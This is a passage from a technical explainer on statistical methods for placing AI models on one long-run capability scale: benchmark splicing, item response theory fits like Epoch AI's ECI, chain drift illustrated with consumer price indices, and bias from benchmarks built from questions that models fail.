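Floor scores can also bias a link in one direction. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models in the data do well on them and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty makes the index overrate any model that later does well on it.

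If models can earn marks by guessing, the builder should correct the scores for this before taking logits. Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options scores 25% on average, so a score of 40% becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 20%. Its logit is then −1.39 instead of −0.41.

The link models should come from several developers, because each developer's models have their own strengths, as with Claude and Gemini on coding and image tests. If M2 and M3 both come from a developer whose models do half a logit better on test B than their general ability predicts, test B will look easier than it is, and M4, from another developer, will be placed about 0.43 A logits too low. Adding more models from the same developer would not help, since they would share the bias. With models from several developers, such biases partly cancel, and any that remain show up as scatter around the line.

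Finally, each link model has to take both tests with the same version, tools, effort setting and number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9% with the one adapted to OpenAI's models, a gap of 6.4 logits, which is more than the distance from M1 to M4. A builder who linked through the adapted score and then added other models' standard scores would badly misplace all of those models.

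What about a link model that lies far from the line? Winsteps suggests that the analyst may drop such a candidate and redraw the line. With only five links this is tempting and risky, because removing the awkward model always makes the fit look better. The builder should look for a cause, such as a different setup, and publish the result with and without the model. (The old benchmark itself may be at fault, which takes separate checks.)

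### When no model took both tests

The best remedy is to create the missing overlap by running more models of middling ability, such as one that scores 80% on A and 15% on B. These are often smaller or slightly older models that nobody thought worth running on the new test. They are much more useful than filling the two gaps in the table by running M1 on test B and M4 on test A. On the fitted line, M1 would score about 1% on B and M4 about 98% on A, so those scores would be almost useless as links.

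Many old models are no longer available. Outsiders can run a closed model only while its developer offers it as a service, and developers withdraw old models to free computers for new ones. After that, only the published scores remain, and stored answers to old questions cannot be used to score a model on new ones. Anyone who has kept a copy of an open-weights model can still run it, but some old models cannot read the long inputs or operate the tools that a newer test requires.

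Price statisticians avoid a similar problem by recording prices for both the old and new baskets of products during an overlap year. The IMF stresses that a statistical office has to commit resources for this in advance. The equivalent for benchmarks is to run each new test on a fixed panel of models as soon as the test appears, and to run each closed model on the newest tests before the developer withdraws the model. A few open-weights models at different levels of ability could stay on the panel indefinitely.

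If no model can be tested on both A and B, a third test, C, may link them if some models have taken A and C and others C and B. The builder links A to C and C to B, and the errors of the two links add up. With many benchmarks, many such routes exist, which is one reason to fit all the tests at once.

Statistical offices also fill gaps by imputation, estimating a missing figure from related ones. In an example from the IMF's *Missing Prices and Quality Adjustment*, a product that cost 5.99 in February is missing from one shop in March. Prices in the other five shops rose by 2.4% on average, so the statistician enters 6.13. Eurostat's *HICP recommendation on bridged overlap* (2021) covers the harder case in which a new product replaces an old one but has no price for the previous month. The method imputes that price and treats its difference from the old product's price as the value of the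 difference in quality.

A benchmark builder could do something similar with a model's successor. Suppose M3 never took test B, but an updated version of it did and scored 20%. If other tests show the update to be 0.3 logits better than M3, the builder can impute a score of about 16% for M3 on B. This assumes that the update improved as much on B as elsewhere. Developers often aim updates at the kinds of tasks that new benchmarks test, and when they do, the assumption fails in the same direction every time. Eurostat asks offices to watch for replacements where the assumptions behind its method fail significantly or systematically, and to change the procedure in those cases.

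Winsteps describes two other ways to link tests without shared candidates. One assumes that the two groups of candidates are equally able on average, which may be reasonable for two large groups of pupils of the same age. It would not work for AI models, because setting the average model of 2026 equal to the average model of 2023 would erase the progress the index is meant to measure.

The other method is "virtual" equating. Experts pair questions from the two tests that look similar in content and difficulty, then shift one scale until the pairs line up. This needs no reruns, so it works even when none of the old models are still available. But it relies on human judgement, and questions that look equally hard to a person may not be equally hard for a model. Such a link can roughly place a new test on the scale, and the index should mark it as an estimate.

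Designers of new benchmarks could make splicing easier by including some questions from the old test. Winsteps suggests at least five shared questions, spread across the range of difficulty. To limit how many people see them, it suggests that they make up no more than about a quarter of a short test. Models that took only one of the tests could then help link the two, as long as testers publish results for each question. The main weakness is that old questions may have leaked into training data, which would make them easier for new models than they were for old ones.

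If two benchmarks have no shared models, shared questions or bridge, the builder should publish two separate series. Even when the link is good, the IMF wants statistical offices to tell users that the old and new series are not strictly comparable, because the basket, the weights and often the methods have changed.

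## Fitting all benchmarks to one scale at once

An index builder can splice two benchmarks by hand, but 38 benchmarks form 703 possible pairs, and different chains of splices from an old benchmark to a new one give slightly different results. A latent ability model instead uses all the scores at once to estimate each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. This method comes from item response theory, which exam researchers use to compare pupils who took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, applies it to AI benchmarks, and Epoch AI's ECI uses the same equation.

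### One curve for each benchmark

The equation predicts the score of model m on benchmark b from three numbers:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- C_m is the model's capability.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise around that point.

The function σ reverses the logit and turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is σ(0), or 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model three units above should score 95%. Predicted scores follow an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steepest in the middle.

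Ho and colleagues chose this shape because they expect scores to stay near the minimum while a test is too hard, then rise roughly in proportion to capability until it becomes too easy. The curve is shallower for tests whose questions vary more in difficulty.

Taking logits of both sides gives logit(score) = α × (C − D), the straight line underlying the slope-adjusted splice of tests A and B. If test A has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the equation gives test B a difficulty of 3.40 and a slope of 1.15. This puts M1 at −0.41 and M4 at 3.75, 4.16 apart as before. That example had six scores and six unknowns, so a perfect fit was guaranteed. The data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* have about five scores for every unknown, so the equation can fail to fit them.

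### Fixing the zero and the unit

The scores alone cannot determine the scale. Suppose a model has a capability of 3 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. The predicted score is σ(1 × (3 − 2)), or 73%. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves this prediction unchanged, because 13 − 12 is still 1. So does multiplying every capability and difficulty by 10 and dividing every slope by 10, because 0.1 × (30 − 20) is also 1. The predictions would stay the same even if the multiplier were negative, which would put the worst model at the top.

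Ho and colleagues remove this freedom by setting the difficulty of one benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. They use WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning. Each of the 179 models has one unknown number, and each of the 38 benchmarks has two, its difficulty and its slope. Fixing both for WinoGrande leaves 179 + 76 − 2 = 253 numbers to estimate.

On the resulting scale, Claude 2.0 has a capability of 1.40, GPT-4 has 1.60, GPT-4o has 1.77 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) has 2.65. On WinoGrande's fitted curve, GPT-5's capability corresponds to a score of 93%. The scale's zero is a convention, so these values do not mean that GPT-5 is about 66% more capable than GPT-4.

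### Least squares with a penalty

Ho and colleagues estimate the 253 numbers by least squares, looking for the values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. They start every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and a standard optimisation program then adjusts them all together, usually in a few seconds.

Least squares alone breaks down for a model with perfect scores on every test it took. The predicted score gets closer to 100% as capability rises but never reaches it, so the best-fitting capability is infinite. Ho and colleagues therefore add regularization, a small penalty on large values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* writes out the expression that the ECI's earlier method minimised, for M models and B benchmarks:

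Σ (predicted score − observed score)² + 0.1 / (M + 2B − 2) × (Σ α_b² + Σ D_b² + Σ C_m²)

With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the factor in front of the penalty is about 0.0004. If a model's only score is 100%, on a test with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, minimising the expression gives it a capability of 3.3. Halving the penalty gives 3.6, and the data provide no basis for choosing between the two. The estimated capability of a model with several mid-range scores barely changes when the penalty does. This is another reason for the ECI's rule that a model needs four scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

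### The data and the robustness checks

The 1,324 scores average about seven per model and 35 per benchmark. When a model had several results on one test under different settings, Ho and colleagues took the highest. This probably raises the scores of popular models a little, since they are tested more often and have more chances of a high score. They left out results from software setups built for one benchmark, such as the many designed for SWE-bench Verified, because few people run them on anything else. The main analysis covers data from 2023 onwards, since earlier scores are sparse.

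The fitted equation accounts for 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. This is accurate enough to distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-5, but a single score can't reliably rank two similar models. The equation fits better on benchmarks with more scores, accounting for 81% of the variation on the average benchmark with more than 40 scores and 71% on the average one with more than 25.

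Ho and colleagues then tested how much the results depended on their choices. They refitted the data 100 times, each time leaving out a random part of the benchmarks. The median rate of frontier progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the refits gave between 0.43 and 0.64. So the trend doesn't depend on a few influential tests. Random removal is less useful for detecting a bias that most of the tests share, because if the full set leans towards mathematics and reasoning, nearly every random subset will too.

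They also tried fixing other benchmarks in place of WinoGrande, and fixing two models instead of a benchmark. The estimates changed very little. Much of this stability follows from the algebra, since without the penalty, fixing a different benchmark would only relabel the scale. The check mainly shows that the penalty is too weak to distort the results. Including models with fewer scores also gave similar results, but with more outliers that looked implausibly strong or weak.

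In the most informative check, the researchers replaced the S-shaped curve with a clipped line, which rises straight from 0% to 100% and is flat outside that range. The clipped line accounted for 86.8% of the variation, against 86.4% for the S-curve, and the two did about equally well in cross-validation, where the researchers fit each curve to part of the data and predicted the rest. But the curves differ near the extremes. A rise from 89% to 99% takes the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 60% on the clipped line, but six times as much on the S-curve. The data can't settle which curve is right, so it remains unclear whether equal steps on the index are equal gains in capability.

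### How the ECI works in late 2026

The ECI keeps the equation but estimates its parameters differently. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best one. The fit starts from prior distributions, which describe what values are possible before seeing the scores, and then gives more weight to combinations of values that make the observed scores likely. A sampling program draws thousands of these combinations, each containing a capability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark.

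Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study that uses the ECI. The fit then needs a rule for how likely each score is, given the predicted one. Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1 and so never allows a score of 105%. Because it cannot produce exactly 0 or 1 either, Epoch AI changes those scores to 0.001 and 0.999. For a predicted score μ, the expected scatter is

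standard deviation = 2 × σ_b × √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b (a separate quantity from the function σ) is the benchmark's own noise level, the scatter at a predicted score of 50%.

For a benchmark with a noise level of 10 percentage points, the scatter is 10 points at a predicted score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2.8 points at 98%. Least squares gave a result 10 points below the prediction the same weight at every predicted score. Under the new rule, that result is one standard deviation below the prediction at 50% and more than three and a half at 98%. The change is sensible if scores near the ceiling are steadier. But one botched run of a strong model on an easy test can now pull down its ECI more than before, so any surprisingly low score on an easy test is worth checking.

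Estimating a separate noise level for each benchmark is risky when a benchmark has few scores. If only three models have taken a test, a well-chosen difficulty and slope may match all three scores almost exactly. The test then appears to have almost no noise, so the fit gives it enormous weight. *The Price of Intelligence* reports that, on its data, separate noise levels collapsed toward zero for benchmarks with few scores, and a fit with the beta distribution had no best solution. The paper instead works with logits and gives all benchmarks one shared noise level.

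The ECI's priors reduce this danger by linking the benchmarks' noise levels. The fit estimates a typical noise level from all the benchmarks, starting from a guess of about 10 percentage points. The estimate for a benchmark with few scores stays close to that typical level unless its data strongly support a different one. The slopes are linked in a similar way. Capability and difficulty have wide, flat priors, and the fit uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power. Epoch AI therefore didn't build an upward trend into the ECI by assuming that newer models are better.

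The current method also fixes the scale differently. No single benchmark has WinoGrande's old role. Instead, the difficulties must add up to zero and the slopes must multiply to 1. Epoch AI then converts each draw to the published scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability at 1.81 and GPT-5's at 2.65, so one unit on the paper's scale is about 24 ECI points. GPT-4's estimate of 1.60 converts to 125, close to the 126 it had in an early version of the ECI, which Epoch AI fitted to 1,123 scores. In that version, LLaMA-65B scored 112, which is 38 points below GPT-5, although the two models have no benchmark in common.

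### What the intervals cover

Epoch AI reports each model's average ECI across the draws, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two reference models have no interval because their scores are fixed at 130 and 150 in every draw. Their capabilities are as uncertain as those of the other models, but this uncertainty appears in the other models' intervals.

Suppose one reference model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has a raw capability of 1.8 in two draws, while the other, GPT-5, has 2.6 in the first and 2.7 in the second. A newer model with a raw capability of 3.4 in both draws has an ECI of 170 in the first and 165.6 in the second. A model at 2.2 in both draws, midway between the reference models in the first, moves only from 140 to 138.9. Uncertainty about the reference models therefore matters most for models far from both of them, including the newest ones.

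For the same reason, readers should judge the gap between two models by subtracting one model's ECI from the other's within each draw and looking at the spread of the differences, rather than by checking whether the models' intervals overlap. An error in GPT-5's capability moves both models in the same direction, so the gap can be more certain than either model's ECI.

The intervals assume that the equation is correct and that a model's errors on different benchmarks are independent. In practice, a model that beats its predicted score on one coding test will often do so on another. The interval may therefore be too narrow for a model with mostly coding scores. The intervals also do not show how the estimates would change with a different choice of benchmarks.

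### Two benchmarks with the same difficulty

WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty (145.4) in Epoch AI's fit, so comparing them shows the effect of the slope. The table gives Epoch AI's expected scores.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
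| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both benchmarks. Multiplying by the slopes gives 0.37 for WeirdML and 0.97 for ARC-AGI, and applying σ gives scores of 59% and 72%. Because the slopes are rounded, the same calculation for ARC-AGI at 140 gives 24% instead of 25%. For the last row, scores of 20% and 80% have logits of −1.39 and 1.39, which are 2.77 apart. Dividing 2.77 by the slopes gives 35 points for WeirdML (slope 0.08) and 13 for ARC-AGI (slope 0.21).

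Reversing the equation shows what a score implies about capability:

C = D + logit(score) / α

A score of 80% corresponds to an ECI of 152 on ARC-AGI and 163 on WeirdML. A benchmark with a steep curve locates a model more precisely, but only within a narrow range of ECI. Near the middle of the curve, a 5-percentage-point error in the score moves the implied ECI by about 1 point on ARC-AGI and 2.5 points on WeirdML.

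Most models' scores imply different capabilities on different tests, so the fitted value is a compromise. Suppose a model scores 80% on ARC-AGI, which implies a capability of 152, and 50% on WeirdML, which implies 145.4. With the two curves held fixed, least squares puts the model at about 150.6. This is closer to the ARC-AGI value because the predicted score changes faster with capability on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

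### New tests that nearly every model fails

When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new test, very different estimates of its difficulty can fit the data well. Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 scores 2%. If scores rise with capability as steeply as they do on ARC-AGI, the test's difficulty is 169. If they rise as slowly as on WeirdML, it is 199. A model at 140 should score 0.2% in the first case and 0.9% in the second, a difference of only two questions on a test of 300.

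Scores near zero show that a test is not easy, but they put almost no upper limit on its difficulty. Averaging over the plausible difficulties can therefore overestimate how hard the test is. Ho and colleagues suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high.

FrontierMath was in a slightly better position in the early ECI data, where its highest score was 27%. But its difficulty, the ECI at which a model scores 50%, was still beyond all the data. GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 25% with an ECI of 150, and o3-mini scored 11% with an ECI of 140.5. A curve through those two points reaches 50% at an ECI of 161, but a curve through GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 10% with an ECI of 146.2, reaches 50% at 154. The full fit is steadier than these two-point curves because it uses many models, but it still depends on extrapolation.

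A benchmark's estimated difficulty is an extrapolation if none of its scores are near or above 50%. Readers can check for this on Epoch AI's ECI page, which plots the actual scores behind each benchmark's curve.

A similar problem occurs at the top of the score range, because the equation assumes that a good enough model would score 100%, and mistakes in a benchmark can make that impossible. If 98.5% were the highest achievable score on ARC-AGI-1, that test alone would imply an ECI of about 165 for all ten models tied at that score, even if some were much more capable than others. Scores on harder tests would raise the estimates for the best of them, and the fit would treat the disagreement between tests as ordinary noise. A builder who knows the true ceiling can rescale the scores to it, as with guessing.

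### Weak links between old and new tests

The fit also produces capability estimates when the benchmarks share too few models to support them. Suppose a set of old benchmarks and a set of new ones had no models in common. The zero and unit of each set's scale could then be chosen independently. A least-squares program with a penalty would still estimate every model's capability, but the penalty pulls both groups towards zero, so the program would place old and new models at roughly similar levels and hide much of the progress between them.

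A Bayesian fit handles this case better because, with wide, flat priors, it would give very wide intervals for the position of one group relative to the other. But real data usually have a few weak links instead of none, like the five models that join GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME at the edges of both tests. If the curve has slightly the wrong shape at the extremes, such links can produce a narrow interval around the wrong answer.

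Before trusting the fit, the builder should count how many models score between about 10% and 90% on both benchmarks in each neighbouring pair. It also helps to remove the strongest link between two eras and refit, which shows how much the gap between old and new models depends on that link.

*The Price of Intelligence* fits its scale in two stages. It first fits only its anchors, the ten benchmarks that link old and new models. It then holds their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else, so a new benchmark with few scores can't distort the shared scale. The drawback is that any fault in the anchors affects every other estimate.

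### Whole benchmarks as single questions

Item response theory normally uses pupils' answers to individual questions. The ECI and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* use average scores, so MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, counts as one item. Splitting a test in two therefore changes its weight. Ho and colleagues chose averages because the individual answers are unavailable for many benchmarks.

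Averages can also hide how difficulty is spread within a benchmark. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have a difficulty of 120 and half have a difficulty of 160, all with a slope of 0.21. The expected score rises from 25% to 45% as capability goes from 120 to 130. It rises only to 55% over the next 20 points, because models in that range answer most of the easy questions correctly and few of the hard ones. It then rises faster again, reaching 75% at 160. No single S-curve has this shape, so the fit would use a shallow curve and treat deviations from it as noise. Models in the middle would seem to have stalled on that test.

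Two models can also reach the same average in different ways. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that models with identical accuracy can disagree on 16% to 66% of individual questions.

### What question-level fits change

*Messier* is a collection of 923,158 records of AI agents' results on 11,891 tasks from 30 benchmarks. Krsteski and colleagues used it to derive capability scores from individual tasks. Their ranking has a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI's, so the two methods broadly agree on the order of the models. A rank correlation does not measure the distances between models, which a long-run index also needs.

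With question-level data, each question has its own difficulty and slope, and the fit can account for guessing directly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets a fixed floor on the chance of a correct answer to each multiple-choice question, such as 25% when there are four options. It first fits all the questions together, then marks a question as saturated if the three most capable reference models all answer it correctly. It re-estimates every model from the remaining questions, keeping the difficulties and slopes of those questions fixed at their values from the first fit. This keeps the new estimates on the old scale, so an index can drop saturated questions without starting a new scale.

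Epoch AI uses the same method for its mathematics and software indices. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general ECI and refits only the models' capabilities, using scores from that field alone. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

Fixed question parameters also make it possible to place a new model on the scale with fewer questions. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions. They then chose questions for each new model one at a time, based on its answers so far. After 16 questions, they could predict the model's scores on 112 other sets of tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. In the simplest version of the theory, a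 question is most informative when the model has a 50% chance of getting it right, so this method avoids questions that are far too easy or too hard.

An index builder could use the technique to test a closed model shortly before its developer withdraws it. The main results exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but a preliminary analysis suggested that the technique works for them too.

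Krumdick and colleagues also give each model several abilities instead of one, which improved their predictions but allows more solutions to fit the data equally well. With two abilities, for example, the builder can rotate the axes as well as shift and stretch them without changing any predicted score. Krumdick and colleagues keep one general ability that affects every question and add a term that favours the one-ability solution, which makes the estimates more stable when a model has answered few questions.

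Finer data create a different problem, because results from the same run are not independent. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, adapts the ECI to individual runs. For each run, the fit uses both the measures on which the agent beat a human reference solution and the margin of its final score, so a near miss counts for more than a complete failure. Because an unusually good run raises both results, the fit includes a shared term for each run. Ten index points equal one logit, so only one reference model, Kimi K2.7 at 0, is needed to fix the scale.

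A benchmark that changes but keeps its name needs similar care. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) fits a capability scale to Artificial Analysis's results. It treats a revised test as a new item if more than half of the models scored both before and after the revision have different scores and the median change is at least one percentage point. Models with scores on both versions then link the two, as they would link two different benchmarks.

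For most older models, only the published averages survive. An index that goes back to 2023 therefore has to use whole-benchmark scores for the early years, even if question-level results are available for the recent ones.

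## Drift in a chained series and revision in a refitted one

New models and tests appear every few months, and the maintainer of a capability index can add them in two ways. Chaining links each new test to the existing scale and leaves every published value unchanged, but an error in a link stays in the series for good. Refitting estimates the whole index again from all the scores, so new data can correct old errors. It can also change published values: a model listed at 150 in March may be listed at 147 in September, although the model has not changed.

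Statistical offices face the same choice with price indices, and they have measured how much error chaining can cause.

### How a chained price index drifts

Suppose a shop sells two goods at €10 each. In the second month the first good is on sale at €5, and in the third month it costs €10 again. A simple index averages the two price ratios each month and multiplies the results:

- Month 2: (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75
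- Month 3: (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5
- Chained index: 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125

Both prices are back where they started, but the index is 12.5% higher. This is called chain drift. Two such sales a year would double the index in three years without any lasting change in price.

The drift in this example comes from taking the arithmetic mean of the ratios, in which a doubling (+100%) counts for more than a halving (−50%). In a geometric mean the two cancel, so the index returns to exactly 1. But the plain geometric mean is free of drift only if every product has a price in every period, and it gives every product the same weight however much of it people buy (Chessa, 2023, *Controlling drift when extending index series of consumer price change over time*).

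Weighting by spending can bring the drift back. Suppose shoppers stock up during the sale, so the good's share of spending rises from 50% to 80%, then falls to 20% the month after. The Törnqvist index, a standard formula, is a geometric mean that weights each good by its average share of spending in the two months compared. The price cut therefore gets a weight of 65%, while the return to the normal price gets only 50%, and the chained index ends about 10% too low.

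| Month | Price of good 1 | Price of good 2 | Share of spending on good 1 | Chained index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10 | €10 | 50% | 1.000 |
| 2 | €5 | €10 | 80% | 0.637 |
| 3 | €10 | €10 | 20% | 0.901 |
| 4 | €10 | €10 | 50% | 0.901 |

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a consumer price index that it chains every month with this formula. It checked data from December 1999 to December 2017 for drift in three ways. The unity test adds an artificial last month with the same prices and quantities as the first, so the index should return to 1. The circularity test compares the chained index with a direct comparison of the first and last months. The third test compares the chained index with one that averages comparisons among the months in a rolling 13-month window.

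By the third test, drift added only 0.11% a year, or 2.1% over the 18 years, while the chained price index rose 39.9%. The other two tests gave similar results overall but depended heavily on the starting month. For a series ending in December 2013, the circularity test shows upward drift of 4.6% if the series starts in December 1999 and 0.4% if it starts a month later, a difference due mostly to seasonal patterns.

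Drift was much larger in some parts of the index. For fresh fruit, the chained index fell by 24% while the direct one rose by 37%. The bureau also found less drift when it updated the weights less often.

Drift can be severe in more detailed data. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025), in *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data*, used British households' purchases of about 290,000 groceries and household products from 2012 to 2019. A monthly chained Törnqvist index showed prices falling by 16%, which they consider implausible, while an index that used all the months together showed a rise of 2.5%. Linking by quarter instead of by month narrowed the gap, but it remained large.

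Comparing the last month directly with the first avoids chaining, but the two months may have few products in common. In the median product category, only 32% of spending in December 2019 was on products that households had also bought in January 2012. Benchmark builders have the same difficulty, because models released even two years apart may have few benchmarks in common.

### Comparing all the months together

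A multilateral index compares two months through every month in the data and takes the geometric mean of the results. In the example, comparing month 3 with month 1 directly gives 1.000, because the prices are the same, and comparing them through month 2 gives 0.901. The formula counts the direct comparison twice, once for each of the two months being compared, so the index is the geometric mean of 1.000, 0.901 and 1.000, which is 0.966.

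When the fourth month's data arrive, month 3 can also be compared with month 1 by way of month 4. That comparison gives 1.000, which raises the average for month 3 to 0.974. The value for month 4 is exactly 1.000, compared with 0.901 on the chained index.

| Month | Chained | Multilateral, using months 1–3 | Multilateral, using months 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.637 | 0.660 | 0.654 |
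| 3 | 0.901 | 0.966 | 0.974 |
| 4 | 0.901 | – | 1.000 |

A multilateral index has no chain drift within a fixed set of months, because comparing two months directly gives the same result as comparing them through a third. But adding a new month changes the earlier values, here from 0.660 to 0.654 and from 0.966 to 0.974. A joint fit of all benchmarks also avoids chain drift, and its earlier values also change when new data are added.

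Statistical offices generally do not accept such revisions to a headline index. The US and British offices revise published consumer price figures only after a significant error, according to Fox and colleagues, and wages and benefits often depend on those figures. Offices that use multilateral methods therefore calculate the index over a rolling window, such as the latest 25 months. Each month they move the window forward, recalculate, and attach only the newest value to the published series.

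They have to choose where to attach it:

- The movement splice uses the change since the previous month.
- The window splice uses the change since the oldest month that the old and new windows share.
- The half splice uses a month in the middle.
- The mean splice averages over all the months the two windows share.

In an example from Chessa with two 13-month windows, the movement splice gives 1.166 for the new month and the window splice gives 1.168. A small difference like this recurs every month, so some drift returns. In Fox and colleagues' preferred version, which uses a 25-month window and a mean splice, the median category drifted by about 1.3 percentage points over the eight years.

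Drift was worst where products came and went quickly. In the paper's regression, each extra percentage point of annual spending that went to products households had not bought the year before was associated with about 0.17 points more drift over the whole period. Seasonal pricing and price promotions made little difference.

The two studies differ on the best splice. Fox and colleagues prefer the mean splice because it doesn't rely on a single month that might be unusual. Chessa got the best results by linking to the value for half a year earlier, taken from the most recent recalculation rather than from the published series. But both found that a 25-month window works well, and the choice of splice mattered little for the Törnqvist version.

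### Whether chains of benchmarks drift too

These studies are about shoppers and prices, so they apply to AI benchmarks only by analogy. In both settings, every link can be wrong, and a chained series never corrects the error. Other parts of the analogy fail. AI models have no equivalent of shoppers stocking up during sales, and adding logits treats gains and losses alike, so a rise of 1 logit followed by a fall of 1 logit returns the series to where it began.

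The total error grows faster with each link when the errors share a direction. Suppose an index has eight links, each with a typical error of 0.2 logits. If the errors are random and independent, some cancel, and the typical total is 0.2 × √8 ≈ 0.57 logits. If every link is off by 0.2 in the same direction, the total is 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 logits.

An error of 1.6 logits would make a model that should score 50% on a test look like one that should score 83%. This error equals about 8 points on the ECI if the test's slope is as steep as ARC-AGI's, and 20 points (the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5) if it is as shallow as WeirdML's. Using more link models reduces the random errors but not an error that all the link models share.

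### Tests built from questions that models fail

One likely source of such a shared error is the way designers choose questions for new tests. To make a test hard, they often run current models on the candidate questions and discard those the models get right. Some of the remaining questions are hard for all models, while others are ones these particular models happened to get wrong. The same models are often the only ones available to link the new test to the old scale.

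Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate questions. Model X has a 90% chance of solving each of 500 easy ones and a 10% chance of solving each of 500 hard ones. Its average score on the full set would be 50%. The designer runs X once and keeps only the questions it fails. These are about 50 easy questions and 450 hard ones. On a fresh run, X scores about 18% on this new test.

Model Y is exactly as capable as X and would also average 50% on the candidates, but its strengths are somewhat different. Among a fifth of the questions, those that are easy for X are hard for Y, and vice versa. Y scores 31% on the 500 questions in the new test, which puts it 0.7 logits above X even though the two are equally capable.

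If X links the new test to the old scale and Y comes out a year later, the index shows progress where there was none. The bias would disappear if exactly the same questions were easy for both models. But in this example, exactly one of them would be right on about 31% of the candidate questions, well within the 16% to 66% range of disagreement that Krsteski and colleagues cite for models with identical accuracy.

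Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is a prominent test built this way. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe testing each submitted question on several frontier models and rejecting those the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models, and these went to human reviewers. Scores at launch ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which took only the text questions. Phan and colleagues call these low scores "partially by design" and warn that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress.

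We can't tell how large the bias is from the launch scores alone, because a model that had no part in the filtering might do better either because the questions weren't filtered against it or because it is more capable.

Older experiments help here because they compare scores on the same data before and after filtering. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), an automatic filter typically cut accuracy by 15% to 35%, and the size of the drop depended on both the model used for filtering and the model being tested. This dependence matters more than the drop itself when linking two benchmarks, because a filter that lowered every model's logit equally would only make the test harder.

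*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering with stronger models lowered the scores of all the models tested. On two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, filtering also changed the models' ranking considerably. Some of that change may be due to chance, because the scores had bunched between 35% and 45%, so closely that a few questions could change a model's rank. Both experiments used models much older than those in today's indices.

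A recent case is *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wrote variants of each question and filtered them similarly, using seven models. This filter is much milder than HLE's, since a question could stay even if most of the models always solved it.

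Question collection ended in July 2026, and the benchmark was published in November. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after collection had ended, and the five best scored between 96% and 98% on a single attempt. The test was therefore close to saturated when it appeared, even though it was built from questions that models had failed. Better models explain some of this, and selecting questions by model failure probably explains some too.

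The pattern of errors supports both explanations. Each question belongs to a family of four that test the same skill, and among the top 12 models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others. This suggests that many failures were specific to a question and did not reflect a missing skill, which is when selecting on failures misleads. But different models tended to fail the same question, and shared weaknesses reduce the bias from selecting on failures. In families where at least three models failed, the worst question accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random question.

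The evidence makes the direction of the bias plausible, but none of these four studies measured its size at a link between two benchmarks. The figure of 0.2 logits per link is only an illustration, and the true bias could be near zero for a mild filter and much higher for a strict one.

### Reducing the bias at a link

The builder should find out which models the designers used to filter questions and, where possible, link through other models of similar ability. If only the filtering models are available, their original answers are useless as scores, because the designers chose questions that these models almost always got wrong. Running the models again removes the part of the bias that comes from bad luck on a single attempt. In the example, this raises X from 0% to 18%, still well below Y's 31%.

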